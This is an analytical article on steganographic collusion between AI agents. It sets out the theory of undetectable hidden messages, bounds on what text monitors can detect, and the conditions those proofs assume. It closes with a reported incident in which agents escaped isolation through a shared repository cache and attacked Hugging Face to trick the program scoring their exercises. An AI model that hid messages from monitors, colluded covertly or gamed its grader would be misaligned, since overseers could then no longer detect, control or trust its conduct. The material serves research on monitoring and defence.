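# Does provable undetectability make it futile to monitor the messages of colluding AI agents?

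## The argument that reading agents' messages is futile

Steganography is hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one. It became a topic in AI safety when companies began to let AI agents (programs built on language models that carry out tasks with little supervision) write to each other in ordinary language. The obvious safeguard is to read what the agents write, but cryptographers have proved that, under certain conditions, two parties can hide a whole conversation inside ordinary text so well that no reader can detect it. Some researchers conclude that reading agents' messages cannot stop the agents from colluding, which here means coordinating, openly or in secret, against the interests of the people they serve or of third parties.

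### The prisoners' problem

The cryptographer Gustavus Simmons published the standard setting for steganography in 1984. Two accomplices in distant cells may write to each other only through trustees who work for the warden, and the warden reads every letter. He allows the letters because he hopes to slip in a forged or altered one that a prisoner will take for genuine. The prisoners know this but accept the terms because they need to plan an escape and have no other way to talk. Their letters must therefore look harmless to the warden and still carry the plan.

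Encryption does not solve the prisoners' problem, because it makes a message unreadable without hiding that the message exists. In *Secret Collusion Among Generative AI Agents*, a talk on the AI version of the problem, Schroeder de Witt (2023) pointed out that encrypted letters do not look like real language, so the warden would send both prisoners to solitary confinement. They need text that reads like ordinary correspondence and that they can plausibly defend as ordinary.

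The worry that a warden might never learn that a hidden channel exists has been part of the problem from the start. Simmons recalled in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* that he had found a way for the prisoners to turn some of the bits that authenticate a letter into a covert channel. They would lose the same number of bits of protection against forgery, but the letter's open content would not change. He added that, under "quite reasonable conditions", the prisoners could make the channel's existence as hard to detect as the underlying cipher was to break.

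### Two seller agents and a text monitor

In 2023, a workshop paper, *A Perfect Collusion Benchmark*, already had language-model agents play a variant of Simmons's problem. In an invented example, two online shops sell the same coffee grinder, and each leaves its pricing to an AI agent. The agents exchange short remarks about stock, delivery times and demand, which helps both shops plan their orders. The agents are the prisoners, and the remarks are their letters. The warden is a text monitor, meaning a person or program that judges the agents only by the messages they exchange. The escape plan is an agreement to raise both prices.

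An honest agent can word the same remark in several ways. Suppose it has four ways to report steady sales and uses each a quarter of the time. Those probabilities are its honest message distribution (cryptographers call it the covertext distribution). A monitor that knows them and reads enough remarks will detect a colluding agent that uses one of the four phrasings 60% of the time. But if the colluding agent's remarks match the honest probabilities exactly, both individually and in sequence, the monitor can't distinguish them from an honest agent's, however many it reads and however much computing power it has.

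The partner can still read the hidden message because both agents share a key, which is secret random data that the monitor does not have. *Undetectable Steganography for Language Models* (Zamir, 2024) presents one such scheme. It guarantees that without the key, nobody can extract the hidden message from a language model's response or distinguish the responses of a model that hides something from those of a model that does not. Hiding the message also does not lower the quality of the text.

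Unlike accomplices, who can agree on a key before their arrest, agents that work for two different shops may have had no chance to agree on one in advance. *Undetectable Conversations Between AI Agents* (2026), by Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University, shows that under its assumptions two agents can still establish a key covertly, in the conversation that the monitor is reading. The paper is listed in the *Accepted Papers* (2026) of FOCS, a leading conference in theoretical computer science.

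How much a remark can hide depends on its entropy, the amount of free choice in its wording, measured in bits. Four equally likely phrasings give two bits, enough to pick one instruction from a list of four, such as holding the price or raising it by one, two or five dollars. Ten such remarks give twenty bits, enough to pick one item from a list of about a million. If the agent instead uses one phrasing 97% of the time and each of the other three 1% of the time, the entropy drops to about 0.24 bits per remark, and the same two-bit instruction takes more than eight remarks on average. An agent with only one permitted phrasing can't hide anything in its wording.

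The monitor discussed so far is passive, meaning that it only reads messages. An active monitor can also change, restrict or replay them. American postal censors did active monitoring in the Second World War when they deleted the X's that lovers put in their letters, moved the hands of watches in the mail and rephrased telegrams. After one censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", the recipient replied "is father dead or deceased?", which suggests that the original wording carried a hidden message.

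*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) also separates monitors by what they can see. Some have access only to the channels between agents, while others can inspect each agent's internal state and simulate the agent. The pessimistic argument is about the weakest monitor in this scheme, a passive reader of text that cannot see the agents' internal states or interfere with their messages.

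### The argument in four steps

Stripped down, the argument runs as follows.

1. There are schemes for hiding messages in ordinary text that no reader without the key can detect.
2. Capable agents can use these schemes.
3. A text monitor sees nothing but the text.
4. Therefore a text monitor cannot stop capable agents from colluding.

Step 1 is a matter of proof. The theorems carry conditions, but where the conditions hold, so does the result.

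Step 2 is a claim about what agents can do, and the early evidence for it was mixed. In his 2023 talk, Schroeder de Witt judged that models of that time were unlikely to sustain provably or perfectly secure schemes without suitable external tools, but he expected the relevant skills to improve fast. Motwani and colleagues also found that models' abilities were limited but grew from one model to the next, with GPT-4 well ahead of its predecessors. Those models are now several generations old, so their failures are weak evidence about current agents.

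Agents also need a reason to hide what they are doing. Motwani and colleagues give a simple model of one. They split an agent's objective *J* into a primary goal *g*, such as profit, and a term *h* for the conditions on reaching it, such as not committing fraud, so that *J* = *g* + *h*. Collusion raises *g*, whether or not it is secret. Overseers punish the collusion they notice, so *h* falls only when the agents collude openly. Put invented numbers on the two sellers: honest trade earns each agent 10, a joint price rise earns it 15, and the fine for collusion is 20. Honest agents end up with 10, open colluders with −5 and secret colluders with 15. (Motwani and colleagues also rank honest work above open collusion in general. That follows only if the fine is larger than the gain, as it is here. Secret collusion comes out on top either way.)

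This model does not require agents that want to deceive anybody. Motwani and colleagues stress that optimisation towards a badly specified objective could be enough, because sharing information can make a task easier. In the model, overseers also create the incentive to conceal collusion by punishing it when it is visible.

Step 3 is true by definition, but an overseer might also have to rely on text for practical reasons, because the two seller agents belong to different firms and neither firm has to let the other or the platform inspect its agent. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) addresses this kind of case, in which the agents answer to different principals and the monitor has to treat them as black boxes.

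Step 4 does not follow from the first three steps, because they concern only hidden messages and collusion is broader than that. *Beyond the Transcript* (2026), drawing on earlier work, treats tacit coordination, cartels that agents form in plain language, and steganographic communication as distinct threats. A theorem about undetectable hidden messages does not apply to two sellers that explicitly discuss a price rise. Nor does it apply to sellers that drift towards high prices without exchanging any message about them, though a text monitor would struggle there for a different reason, which is that there are no relevant messages to read.

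The conclusion also assumes that overseers only read messages. Critics can reply that text monitors still catch open or clumsy collusion. They can add that altering messages can limit the hidden information they carry, that developers can examine the agents instead of their messages, and that auditors can check how the agents behave.

### What the pessimists claim

Most of the published statements stop short of step 4. Motwani and colleagues write that perfectly secure hidden messages could pose security challenges that "cannot be overcome through communications monitoring alone". The word "alone" matters because the paper also proposes other measures, including filtering the data that models learn from and restricting their access to certain tools.

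Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* that coordination between agents can be indistinguishable from benign interaction even when an overseer observes all communication, and that secret collusion "may completely evade" conventional oversight. They limit the second claim to passive oversight, which they define as oversight that does not modify the agents' messages. They recommend that engineers design systems that put an upper bound on the harm from undetectable threats, and that overseers look for the consequences of covert communication instead of the communication itself.

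Vaikuntanathan and Zamir make the most precise claim, that auditing transcripts cannot by itself rule out covert coordination between AI agents. Their theorem supports this conclusion, but it does not show how often agents will coordinate covertly or how many will do it badly.

Schroeder de Witt worded the argument most strongly in *Secret Collusion Among Generative AI Agents*, a talk at the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies. He argued that advanced agents' ability to use "perfect stealth" will soon be the biggest concern in AI safety, and that information-theoretic undetectability undermines current approaches to multi-agent security. Even so, his abstract ends by asking how to design systems in which undetectable actions cannot cause unacceptable damage. Schroeder de Witt (2026) made that question harder to answer by arguing, in *A Note on the Strategic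 Confinement Problem*, that limiting how much information leaks need not limit the harm.

Other writers have drawn stronger conclusions than the people who work on the theorems. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses the information theory to derive a lower bound on detection error that "no purely behavioral analyzer can cross". That seems too broad, because the bound applies to a monitor that compares messages with the honest message distribution, and an agent's behaviour includes more than messages, such as the prices it sets. The survey itself describes an auditing framework, Colosseum, that detects collusion from statistical dependencies between agents' behaviour.

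### Three jobs for a monitor

Saying that monitoring cannot rule out collusion is a much weaker claim than saying that monitoring is futile. A customs officer who opens one suitcase in fifty cannot rule out smuggling, but few people would therefore call the inspections pointless. Whether text monitoring is worth doing depends on whether an overseer wants to certify that no collusion occurs, catch some of it, or make it harder.

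A hypothetical example shows the difference between certifying that agents are honest and catching those that collude. Of 1,000 pairs of seller agents, 100 collude. Half of those use an undetectable scheme, and the other 50 are careless, either colluding openly or hiding their messages badly. A text monitor catches 45 of the careless pairs and raises no false alarms. Of the 955 pairs left with a clean record, 55 collude, so the chance that a clean pair is colluding falls from 10% to just under 6%. Catching all 50 careless pairs would lower it to about 5%, and no further reading would lower it more. A clean record is therefore a poor certificate of honesty, and the theorems imply that reading messages cannot provide a reliable one. The monitor still does fairly well at catching colluders, finding 45 of the 100 colluding pairs.

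The result depends heavily on the assumption that colluding pairs are split evenly between careful and careless. If all 100 colluding pairs had an undetectable scheme, the monitor would catch none of them except by luck, and the overseer would learn nothing from a clean record. The pessimistic conclusion would then hold in full for passive text monitors. Much of the dispute is therefore about step 2 and about how many colluding agents will be able to collude undetectably.

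Monitoring can deter collusion without being certain to catch it. With the earlier payoffs of 10 for honest trade and 15 for collusion, and a fine of 20, an agent that risks detection expects 15 minus 20 times the chance of being caught. Honest trade becomes the better choice once that chance exceeds one in four. The model of Motwani and colleagues also deducts nothing from the agents' payoffs for hiding their messages, although hiding requires a key, the skill to use it and enough freedom of wording. Sellers that need eight remarks to convey one instruction also coordinate more slowly than sellers that can name a price.

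This deterrent fails against agents whose hidden messages exactly match the distribution of honest messages. Any rule the monitor applies to the text will flag honest agents and these colluders equally often, so both face the same expected fine and the colluders stay 5 ahead. The threat still deters agents that have no such scheme, and it may deter agents that have one but cannot be sure the match is exact.

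## What the undetectability theorems prove and assume

The claim that some schemes hide messages from every reader without the key goes back to a 1998 definition by the cryptographer Christian Cachin. According to Quanta Magazine, Claude Shannon worked out the rules for perfectly secure encryption in 1949 but did not address steganography, and Cachin later took a similar approach to it.

### Cachin's definition

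Cachin compared two probability distributions. *P* is the honest message distribution, and *Q* is the distribution of a colluding agent's messages when they carry hidden content. The relative entropy between them is

D(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *P*(*m*) ln(*P*(*m*)/*Q*(*m*)),

where the sum runs over every possible message *m*. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. A scheme is ε-secure against a passive monitor if the relative entropy is at most ε, and perfectly secure if it is zero.

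The coffee-grinder seller's honest remarks use four phrasings equally often. If the seller colludes and uses one phrasing 30% of the time, splitting the rest equally among the other three, the relative entropy is about 0.006 nats. If that phrasing's share rises to 60%, the relative entropy is about 0.25 nats.

In Cachin's model, as Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*, the monitor knows the honest distribution and may also know how the agents generate their key and how likely each hidden message is. It does not know the key, the hidden message or the sender's random numbers. Under perfect security, knowing the entire method would not help the monitor detect hidden messages, because *Q* is an average over all the keys the agents might hold.

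### From relative entropy to a ceiling on detection

One measure of a monitor's quality is its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random guilty case above a random innocent one. An AUC of ½ is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) showed that no text monitor can have an AUC above ½ + √(ε/2) against an ε-secure scheme. The paper only sketches the proof, so the version below fills in the steps.

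1. Treat the monitor as a rule that gives each message a suspicion score. Its AUC is the probability that a random message with hidden content scores higher than a random honest one, with ties counting half.
2. Suppose for a moment that both messages are honest. Neither is more likely to score higher, so the AUC is exactly ½.
3. Now replace one of the two with a message that has hidden content. The scores depend only on the messages, and no processing of a message can make two distributions easier to tell apart than they already were. This is the data-processing principle. It means that the probability of the higher score can rise by at most the total variation distance between *P* and *Q*, written TV, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that *P* and *Q* give to any set of messages. So the AUC is at most ½ + TV.
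4. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, puts TV at no more than √(D(*P*‖*Q*)/2) when relative entropy is in nats. Since the relative entropy is at most ε, the AUC is at most ½ + √(ε/2).

These steps don't depend on the kind of monitor. The score could come from a word count, a large language model or a suspicious human reader, and it could involve random choices.

The ceiling is 0.5, or chance, when ε = 0, and 0.5 + √0.01 = 0.6 when ε = 0.02. Its margin above chance grows with the square root of ε, so colluders must cut ε to a quarter to halve that margin. Lowering the ceiling from 0.6 to 0.55, for example, requires ε = 0.005. At ε = 0.5 the ceiling reaches 1 and no longer restricts the monitor.

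Total variation also limits a monitor that flags messages, because its detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most TV. At ε = 0.02, where TV is at most 0.1, a monitor that wrongly flags 5% of honest messages will flag at most 15% of the messages with hidden content.

The bound is an upper limit on AUC, and real monitors may fall well short of it. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly tighter bound, ½ + TV − TV²/2. For the seller that uses one phrasing 60% of the time, TV is 0.35, so the formula based on ε gives a limit of about 0.86 and the tighter one gives 0.79. The best possible monitor of single remarks, which just flags the favoured phrasing, has an AUC of 0.675.

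A small ε in Cachin's test guarantees that detection is hard, but a scheme with a large ε can also be almost impossible to detect from one message. If honest sellers use some rare phrasing once in a thousand remarks and the colluder never does, the relative entropy is infinite, because *Q* gives that phrasing probability zero. Yet TV is only 0.001, and no monitor of single remarks can have an AUC above 0.501.

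For a conversation, *P* and *Q* have to be distributions over whole transcripts, because matching each message separately can fail to hide the difference. Pandey and colleagues give a simple example with two message bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1 whether or not the sender is honest. An honest sender's bits are independent, so they agree half the time, while a dishonest sender always makes them agree. A monitor that sees both bits therefore has some evidence about which sender it is watching, even though neither bit is informative alone.

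Imperfect schemes also become easier to detect over many messages, because the relative entropies of independent messages add up. For example, 25 messages with 0.02 nats each reach 0.5 nats, and the ceiling disappears. If a scheme's whole transcript has exactly the honest distribution, its relative entropy stays at zero however many messages the agents send.

### Perfect security for language models

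Wang and Moulin noted in *Perfectly Secure Steganography* that the few perfectly secure schemes that then existed hid information at a rate that shrank towards zero. They proved that agents with a shared key can sustain a positive rate, at least when the honest messages are independent draws from one distribution.

*Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) extended perfect security to sources in which each message may depend on a limited number of earlier ones. The sender needs to know only an upper limit on how far back this dependence goes. As the blocks of text get longer, the number of hidden bits per message approaches the entropy of the source, which is the most the channel can carry. The paper also shows that some such assumption about the source is unavoidable, because schemes that assume nothing about it run into computational limits.

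Schroeder de Witt and colleagues removed the restriction to particular kinds of source by proving that perfectly secure schemes exist for any honest distribution when the parties share a key. They also presented what were, to their knowledge, the first algorithms with that guarantee. A sender can calculate the honest distribution for text from a language model, which nobody can do for ordinary human letters, because the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word).

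The researchers also measured the relative entropy between actual outputs and the honest distribution, using GPT-2 for text, another model for speech and a third for images. For their own scheme it was about as small as rounding error, and for three earlier methods it was many orders of magnitude larger. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is weak by current standards, but that hardly affects the result, because the proof uses the model's probabilities and doesn't depend on how capable the model is.

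In the same experiments, the available entropy was 5.32 bits per token in the random-noise channel and 0.35 in the speech channel. A 20-bit instruction would need about four tokens of noise but at least 57 tokens of speech on average.

The honest distribution in these experiments was the model's own output. A perfectly secure scheme of this kind gives text with hidden content the same distribution as the text that model would otherwise have written under the same prompt and settings. If honest agents in the same job run on a different model, or follow a prompt that the colluder does not know, the colluder may be matching the wrong distribution. The theorem would still hold, but it would protect the colluder only from a monitor that made the same mistake about what honest messages look like.

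Monitors can also have trouble establishing the honest distribution. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, argue that building a reference distribution for language models' written reasoning is circular, because an overseer must already know which texts are free of hidden content to define what such texts look like. Normal reasoning also varies between models and training methods, so a reference from one model may not suit another. Cachin's model assumes the monitor knows the honest distribution, which makes the impossibility result stronger. A real monitor may lack that knowledge, although the sender needs it for the scheme to work.

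### Undetectable in feasible time

Perfect security can require many shared secret bits. In one keyed case that Pandey and colleagues analyse, the sender and receiver need a fresh secret bit for every message. If two agents hold a long hidden conversation using only a short key, say 128 bits, a monitor with unlimited computing power could try all 2¹²⁸ keys and see which one produces a sensible hidden text. That is about 3.4 × 10³⁸ attempts, far more than any real monitor could make.

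A weaker, computational definition takes account of this. *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) uses this definition, which Anwar and colleagues distinguish from Cachin's statistical one. A test reads a conversation and either flags it or does not. Its advantage is the difference between how often it flags conversations with hidden content and how often it flags honest ones. A scheme is computationally undetectable if every test that runs in feasible time has a negligible advantage. A feasible running time grows at most polynomially with the length of the key, and a negligible advantage shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in that length.

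The argument about AUC also applies here, with one change. A feasible monitor can produce an honest conversation, score it, and compare that score with the suspect conversation's. This comparison is a feasible test, so the monitor's AUC can exceed ½ by at most a negligible amount. The relative entropy between the two distributions may be large, but no feasible computation can use it.

These guarantees depend on a hardness assumption. The proofs show that anyone with a successful test could use it to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. Nobody has proved that such problems are hard, and a proof would show that P does not equal NP. But much of the internet's security relies on the same kind of assumption, and an overseer would be unwise to count on it being false.

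Zamir (2024) obtained his keyed result for language models in *Excuse me, sir?* by extending earlier work with Christ and Gunn on undetectable watermarks, which are hidden marks that let a key holder recognise a model's output. A developer may want to mark its model's text without making the text worse, so the research behind the pessimistic argument also has a protective use.

In Vaikuntanathan and Zamir's keyless result, agents with no prior shared secret establish a key as they talk. The result depends on hardness assumptions and requires enough of the agents' messages to have at least constant min-entropy.

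The min-entropy of a message measures how hard it is to guess, and equals −log₂ of the probability of its likeliest version. A message with four equally likely phrasings has a min-entropy of two bits, the same as its ordinary entropy. If a seller instead uses one stock phrase half the time and otherwise picks evenly among a thousand others, the ordinary entropy is about six bits, but the min-entropy is only one bit, because a guess at the stock phrase is right half the time. "Constant" means that the min-entropy never drops below a fixed floor, however much security the agents ask for. With a floor of half a bit, no version of the message can have a probability above about 71%.

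Pandey and colleagues report that this guarantee holds even against a passive monitor that knows the agents' private contexts, provided the monitor is limited to feasible tests. Schroeder de Witt likewise writes that agents don't need a shared secret key if the channel has enough entropy. Denamganaï, by contrast, states that every scheme of this kind needs a resource that only the two parties share. That fits the keyed schemes the paper discusses, but the keyless result shows that the agents don't need to have the secret before they start talking.

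### Some schemes or all schemes

The theorems prove that, under their conditions, a scheme exists against which every passive text monitor does no better than chance, or only negligibly better in the computational case.

The theorems show that the agents can fix their scheme before they know anything about the monitor, and that even a better or secret monitor gains nothing against it by reading messages alone. This is a much stronger result than showing that for every monitor there is some scheme that evades it. If only the weaker result held, an overseer could keep its monitor secret, or run several at once, and hope that the colluders had prepared for the wrong one.

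Not every scheme evades every monitor, as the seller with the favourite phrasing shows. An agent may use a poor scheme because it knows no better one, cannot carry out a better one reliably, or was rewarded in training for the first scheme that worked. The theorems do not address step 2 of the pessimistic argument, that capable agents can use the good schemes.

The same confusion can mislead someone who tests monitors, because a detectable scheme can look undetectable to monitors that don't know the sender's method. Pandey and colleagues had a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, write short messages that assigned incident reports to the right department. A sender hid one private bit in each message by slightly altering the honest distribution. Monitors that examined the messages' structure, their characters, or how surprising the text was to a language model had AUCs between 0.49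 and 0.50, about what chance would give. A monitor that knew the sender's method reached an AUC of 0.645 on single messages, close to the ceiling of 0.671 that the researchers had calculated from honest messages. When the sender instead kept almost exactly to the honest distribution, the informed monitor also fell to about chance.

So showing that a scheme is undetectable requires a proof about the distributions. However many monitors fail to detect it, the next one may succeed. An overseer whose monitor detects one scheme also learns little about agents that use a different scheme.

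### What the theorems leave open

All these results are about the distribution of messages, so they don't cover a monitor that sees more than the messages. How much the extra information helps depends on what it is.

Pandey and colleagues give an example in which two senders produce identical distributions of messages. One fills a spare bit of each message at random, and the other copies a private fact into it. A monitor that sees only the messages can do no better than guess which sender it faces. If it also learns the private fact behind a message, it can identify the sender from that one message three times out of four. But if the second sender scrambles the fact with a fresh key bit shared with the receiver, the monitor can again do no better than guess, even when it knows the fact.

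An overseer who wants to examine the agents would therefore need more than the information they work from. In the keyed case, the key has to be stored somewhere, perhaps in an agent's memory or instructions, and the proofs assume that the monitor cannot see it. In the keyless case, there is no prior key to find, but the agents still have to compute and use a secret during the conversation. Theorems about messages do not establish whether an inspector could find traces of this inside the agents, which is a question for experiments on real models.

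The theorems also do not guarantee that hidden content survives if an overseer rewords the messages. Perfect security means only that messages with hidden content have the same distribution as honest ones when they leave the sender. An overseer that can rewrite every message may therefore be able to destroy the hidden content without knowing which messages carry it, even if the scheme is impossible to detect.

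Two of the papers reach different conclusions about whether it helps to monitor the receiver's actions, because they make different assumptions about the receiver. Pandey and colleagues assume a fixed receiver whose response to each message the monitor already knows. They prove that once the distribution of messages is fixed, watching the receiver act on them gives the monitor no further information. Anwar and colleagues consider a receiver that can decode the hidden content and may respond to it in ways that an agent without the code would not. They argue that even perfectly secure messages can therefore show in the receiver's actions. Their assumption is usually more realistic for collusion, since a hidden instruction to raise the price would have no effect if the partner shop's agent reacted to every remark just as an honest agent would. However, the change in the agent's behavior may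 come too late for the monitor to prevent harm, or may look like a normal business decision.

"Honest" also has a weaker meaning in these theorems than in everyday speech. The honest distribution is a baseline, and Pandey and colleagues point out that messages which follow it may already reveal private information. Their own baseline model was instructed not to disclose certain administrative details, but 18.8% of its messages stated at least one. So even if an agent's messages provably matched the baseline exactly, they could still be harmful.

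The guarantees also assume that the sender has some control over which message is sent. A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, but the software around it normally makes the random draw. Pandey and colleagues note that the hiding method in their first experiment requires control of this sampling process, which an attacker might gain by tampering with the software that runs the agent. Without that control, it may be much harder for a model to follow a probability distribution exactly. How many future agents will have this control, and how many will meet the other conditions in the table, are empirical questions.

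| Condition | What the theorems require | What follows if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Key or hardness assumption | Perfect security needs a secret key that both agents hold in advance. Computational undetectability needs a problem that is hard to solve, together with a shared key or, in the keyless result, enough min-entropy. | A monitor with the key can read the hidden content. If the problem turns out to be easy, a feasible test may detect the scheme. |
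| Knowledge of the honest distribution | The sender can calculate the honest distribution or draw messages from it, and can match it over the whole conversation. | The two distributions differ, and a monitor that knows the honest one may do better than chance. |
| Control over the choice of message | The sender can influence which of the possible honest messages goes out, using random numbers that the monitor does not know. | The agent cannot carry out the scheme, or carries it out imperfectly and leaves a statistical trace. |
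| Entropy | Honest messages leave enough free choice. The keyless result needs a fixed minimum in enough of them. | The hidden channel becomes slow, and with only one possible message it disappears. |
| Passive monitor | The monitor reads the messages and does nothing else. It does not alter them, inspect the agents or test how the receiver reacts. | The proofs no longer settle the matter, and the outcome depends on what the overseer does. |

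## What a text monitor can still detect

An agent that fails to meet one of these conditions can still hide messages, but the distribution of its messages will usually differ slightly from that of honest messages. A monitor can learn almost nothing from one such message but may learn a good deal from thousands, because the small differences add up.

### How evidence accumulates

Suppose that a colluding agent's messages are independent of one another and that each has a relative entropy of 0.0002 nats. The bound that follows from Cachin's definition then limits any monitor's AUC on a single message to ½ + √0.0001, or 0.51. Over 100 messages, the relative entropy adds up to 0.02 nats and the limit rises to 0.6. Over 2,500 messages, the relative entropy reaches 0.5 nats and the limit reaches 1, so the bound no longer restricts the monitor.

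These figures are upper limits, so a real monitor may detect less. For the coffee-grinder seller, a relative entropy of 0.0002 nats corresponds to using one of the four phrasings about 25.9% of the time instead of 25%. The best possible monitor knows which phrasing the colluder favours and counts how often it appears.

| Remarks read | Ceiling on AUC | AUC of the best possible monitor |
|---|---|---|
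| 1 | 0.51 | 0.504 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 2,500 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.92 |

Even after 10,000 remarks, this monitor would catch only about 37% of such colluders if it wrongly flagged 1% of honest sellers. A monitor whose designers did not know which phrasing to count would do worse.

The sums also assume independent messages, and they can underestimate the information in correlated ones. In the two-bit example of Pandey and colleagues, the sum is zero, yet the pair of bits is informative. Colluders that repeat a pattern across messages may therefore be easier to detect than the sum indicates. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, an August 2026 paper by Mohamed Chahine Ghanem of Keele University, treats the sum as a safe overestimate when messages are positively correlated, which is not true in general.

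### The square-root law

Colluders can respond by hiding less in each message. For small deviations, relative entropy grows with the square of the deviation, so a seller that halves its excess use of the favoured phrasing cuts the relative entropy of each remark to a quarter. To keep the total relative entropy constant over *n* remarks, the seller must shrink the deviation in proportion to 1/√*n*. In schemes that alter an existing text or image, the number of hidden bits is roughly proportional to the number of alterations, so the total that a colluder can safely hide grows as *n* × 1/√*n* = √*n*, which is known as the square-root law of steganographic capacity.

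*Information Forensics and Security* (2023), a review of the field, states the law for images: someone who sends *n* images has to keep the hidden payload proportional to √*n* to avoid near-certain detection. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (2009) formally proves the law for imperfect schemes. The proof assumes that the honest material comes from a stationary Markov chain, in which each element depends only on the one before it and the probabilities never change, and that the sender's alterations are independent of one another. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* explains that the law also holds within one long document under the right conditions.

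The law affects agents that run for months in two opposite ways. If a pair of sellers can safely hide 20 bits in 10,000 remarks, it can hide only 200 bits in a million. Sellers that want to agree on a new price every week must keep sending hidden bits, so with an imperfect scheme they will eventually have to stop or risk detection. But sellers that need to agree only once benefit from a long conversation, because spreading the same 20 bits over more remarks makes them harder to detect.

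The law does not apply to perfectly secure schemes, whose capacity grows in proportion to the amount of text. The 2009 proof concerned digital media such as photographs, where perfect security is unlikely because neither side knows the honest distribution exactly. Language-model agents, however, write the text themselves. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) notes that senders with write access to the covertext can exceed the law's limit and hide an amount proportional to the covertext's length. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) advises taking the law "with a pinch of salt" and attributes the conflicting results to disagreement about which hiding algorithms are realistic. The law therefore constrains agents that improvise a code, but probably not agents that can calculate and match their own model's probabilities.

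### The monitor's uncertain baseline

Errors in the monitor's estimate of honest text accumulate just as evidence of collusion does. Suppose an update to the honest sellers' model makes them use one phrasing 25.9% of the time, while the monitor's estimate is still 25%. After 10,000 remarks, the monitor will rate these sellers exactly as suspicious as the colluder in the table, and more remarks will strengthen the false evidence against them. Long records therefore let a monitor detect small deviations only if the error in its estimate of the honest distribution is smaller than those deviations.

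As Anwar and colleagues argued, nobody has a trusted sample of honest AI-written messages from which to estimate this distribution. Overseers therefore tend to fall back on asking another language model whether a text looks illegible or suspicious. Anwar and colleagues point out that this check can miss hidden content that looks entirely normal, and a text monitor did fail in an Oxford experiment with agents playing blackjack. The check can also flag odd wording that is a harmless product of training. Anwar and colleagues cite a passage of reasoning by OpenAI's o3 model whose word choices are so strange that it is unclear whether the model was encoding something or just writing oddly.

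Ghanem proposes comparing suspect agents with a control group, so that an overseer would not have to define normal text. His monitor has access only to the agents' messages, tool calls and timing. His simulations use groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents, up to half of which collude. The agents bid in procurement auctions, review grant applications or papers, or check each other's code.

The monitor combines several kinds of evidence. One test measures whether what agents write predicts the outcome, such as which supplier wins, across repeated runs. Another shuffles the agents' identities, which should make no difference if the agents are honest. Ghanem then runs populations that do not collude and sets the alarm threshold so that only 1% or 0.1% of those runs would exceed it. This largely solves the baseline problem in a laboratory, where the experimenter knows which runs are honest, but a marketplace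 operator can't be sure that its control group is honest.

The colluders in this design also adapt. For up to eight rounds, a search procedure changes their code and keeps those changes that lower the monitor's score without reducing the hidden message rate below a set minimum. The procedure has information about how the monitor works but no access to the runs used to set the threshold.

The paper contains no measured detection rates. Ghanem labels all the numbers in his results tables "illustrative placeholders" for experiments still to come, so they are not evidence of how often such a monitor succeeds or how quickly colluders learn to evade it.

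The theoretical part does not depend on those numbers. For example, a monitor that sees only a quarter of the colluders' messages has at most a quarter of the relative entropy available, which halves the upper limit on how far its detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate. Ghanem also argues that there is a rate of hidden communication below which no monitor of this kind beats chance. That is consistent with perfectly secure schemes. With imperfect schemes, any constant rate eventually becomes detectable as the record grows, so the claim conflicts with the square-root law unless the record has a fixed length. Ghanem adds that tools give colluders more places to hide content. This should raise the rate at which they can communicate unnoticed, but he says it lowers that rate.

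The paper is more useful as a list of things to test. Monitors that start afresh each session lose evidence that builds up across sessions, so Ghanem suggests keeping a summary of each agent's record. He warns that agents instructed to collude may be easier to detect than agents that learn to collude through training. He also says that tests should include agents that coordinate openly, because a monitor built to find hidden content can miss them.

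### Collusion in readable text

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI colluded without hiding what they wrote. OpenAI had given them hacking exercises from a benchmark called ExploitGym and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate through the cache of a software repository they all used. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, mostly hoping to learn how to trick the program that scored their exercises.

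The agents wrote terse English, with underscores in place of spaces. They asked questions, offered help and shared ideas and results. They posted files in fragments, and METR decoded 4,489 of the 5,855 files it identified. The agents used cryptography only to sign 429 messages to prevent impersonation, so anyone could still read what those messages said.

METR's investigators could read the agents' messages but often needed a lot of context to interpret them, while other agents seemed to understand them immediately. METR suggests that the agents shared context because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

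The volume of messages was also a problem. Between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July the board received about 63,000 messages, not counting files, or roughly 520 an hour. A person who spent ten seconds on each would read 360 an hour. The investigators delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. The agents doing the reading ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that they had lied in some of their analysis. An overseer that uses AI models to monitor other AI models' messages has the same problems.

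OpenAI ran the repository, so it could have read the board before the attack. The dates show how much warning that could have given.

- **26 June:** Agents were already leaving each other messages in the repository.
- **4–6 July:** Heavy traffic from agents caused an outage. OpenAI began a security investigation and switched to a fresh copy of the repository, which erased the messages.
- **8 July:** After OpenAI restarted its experiments, an agent set up the main board at about 23:00 UTC.
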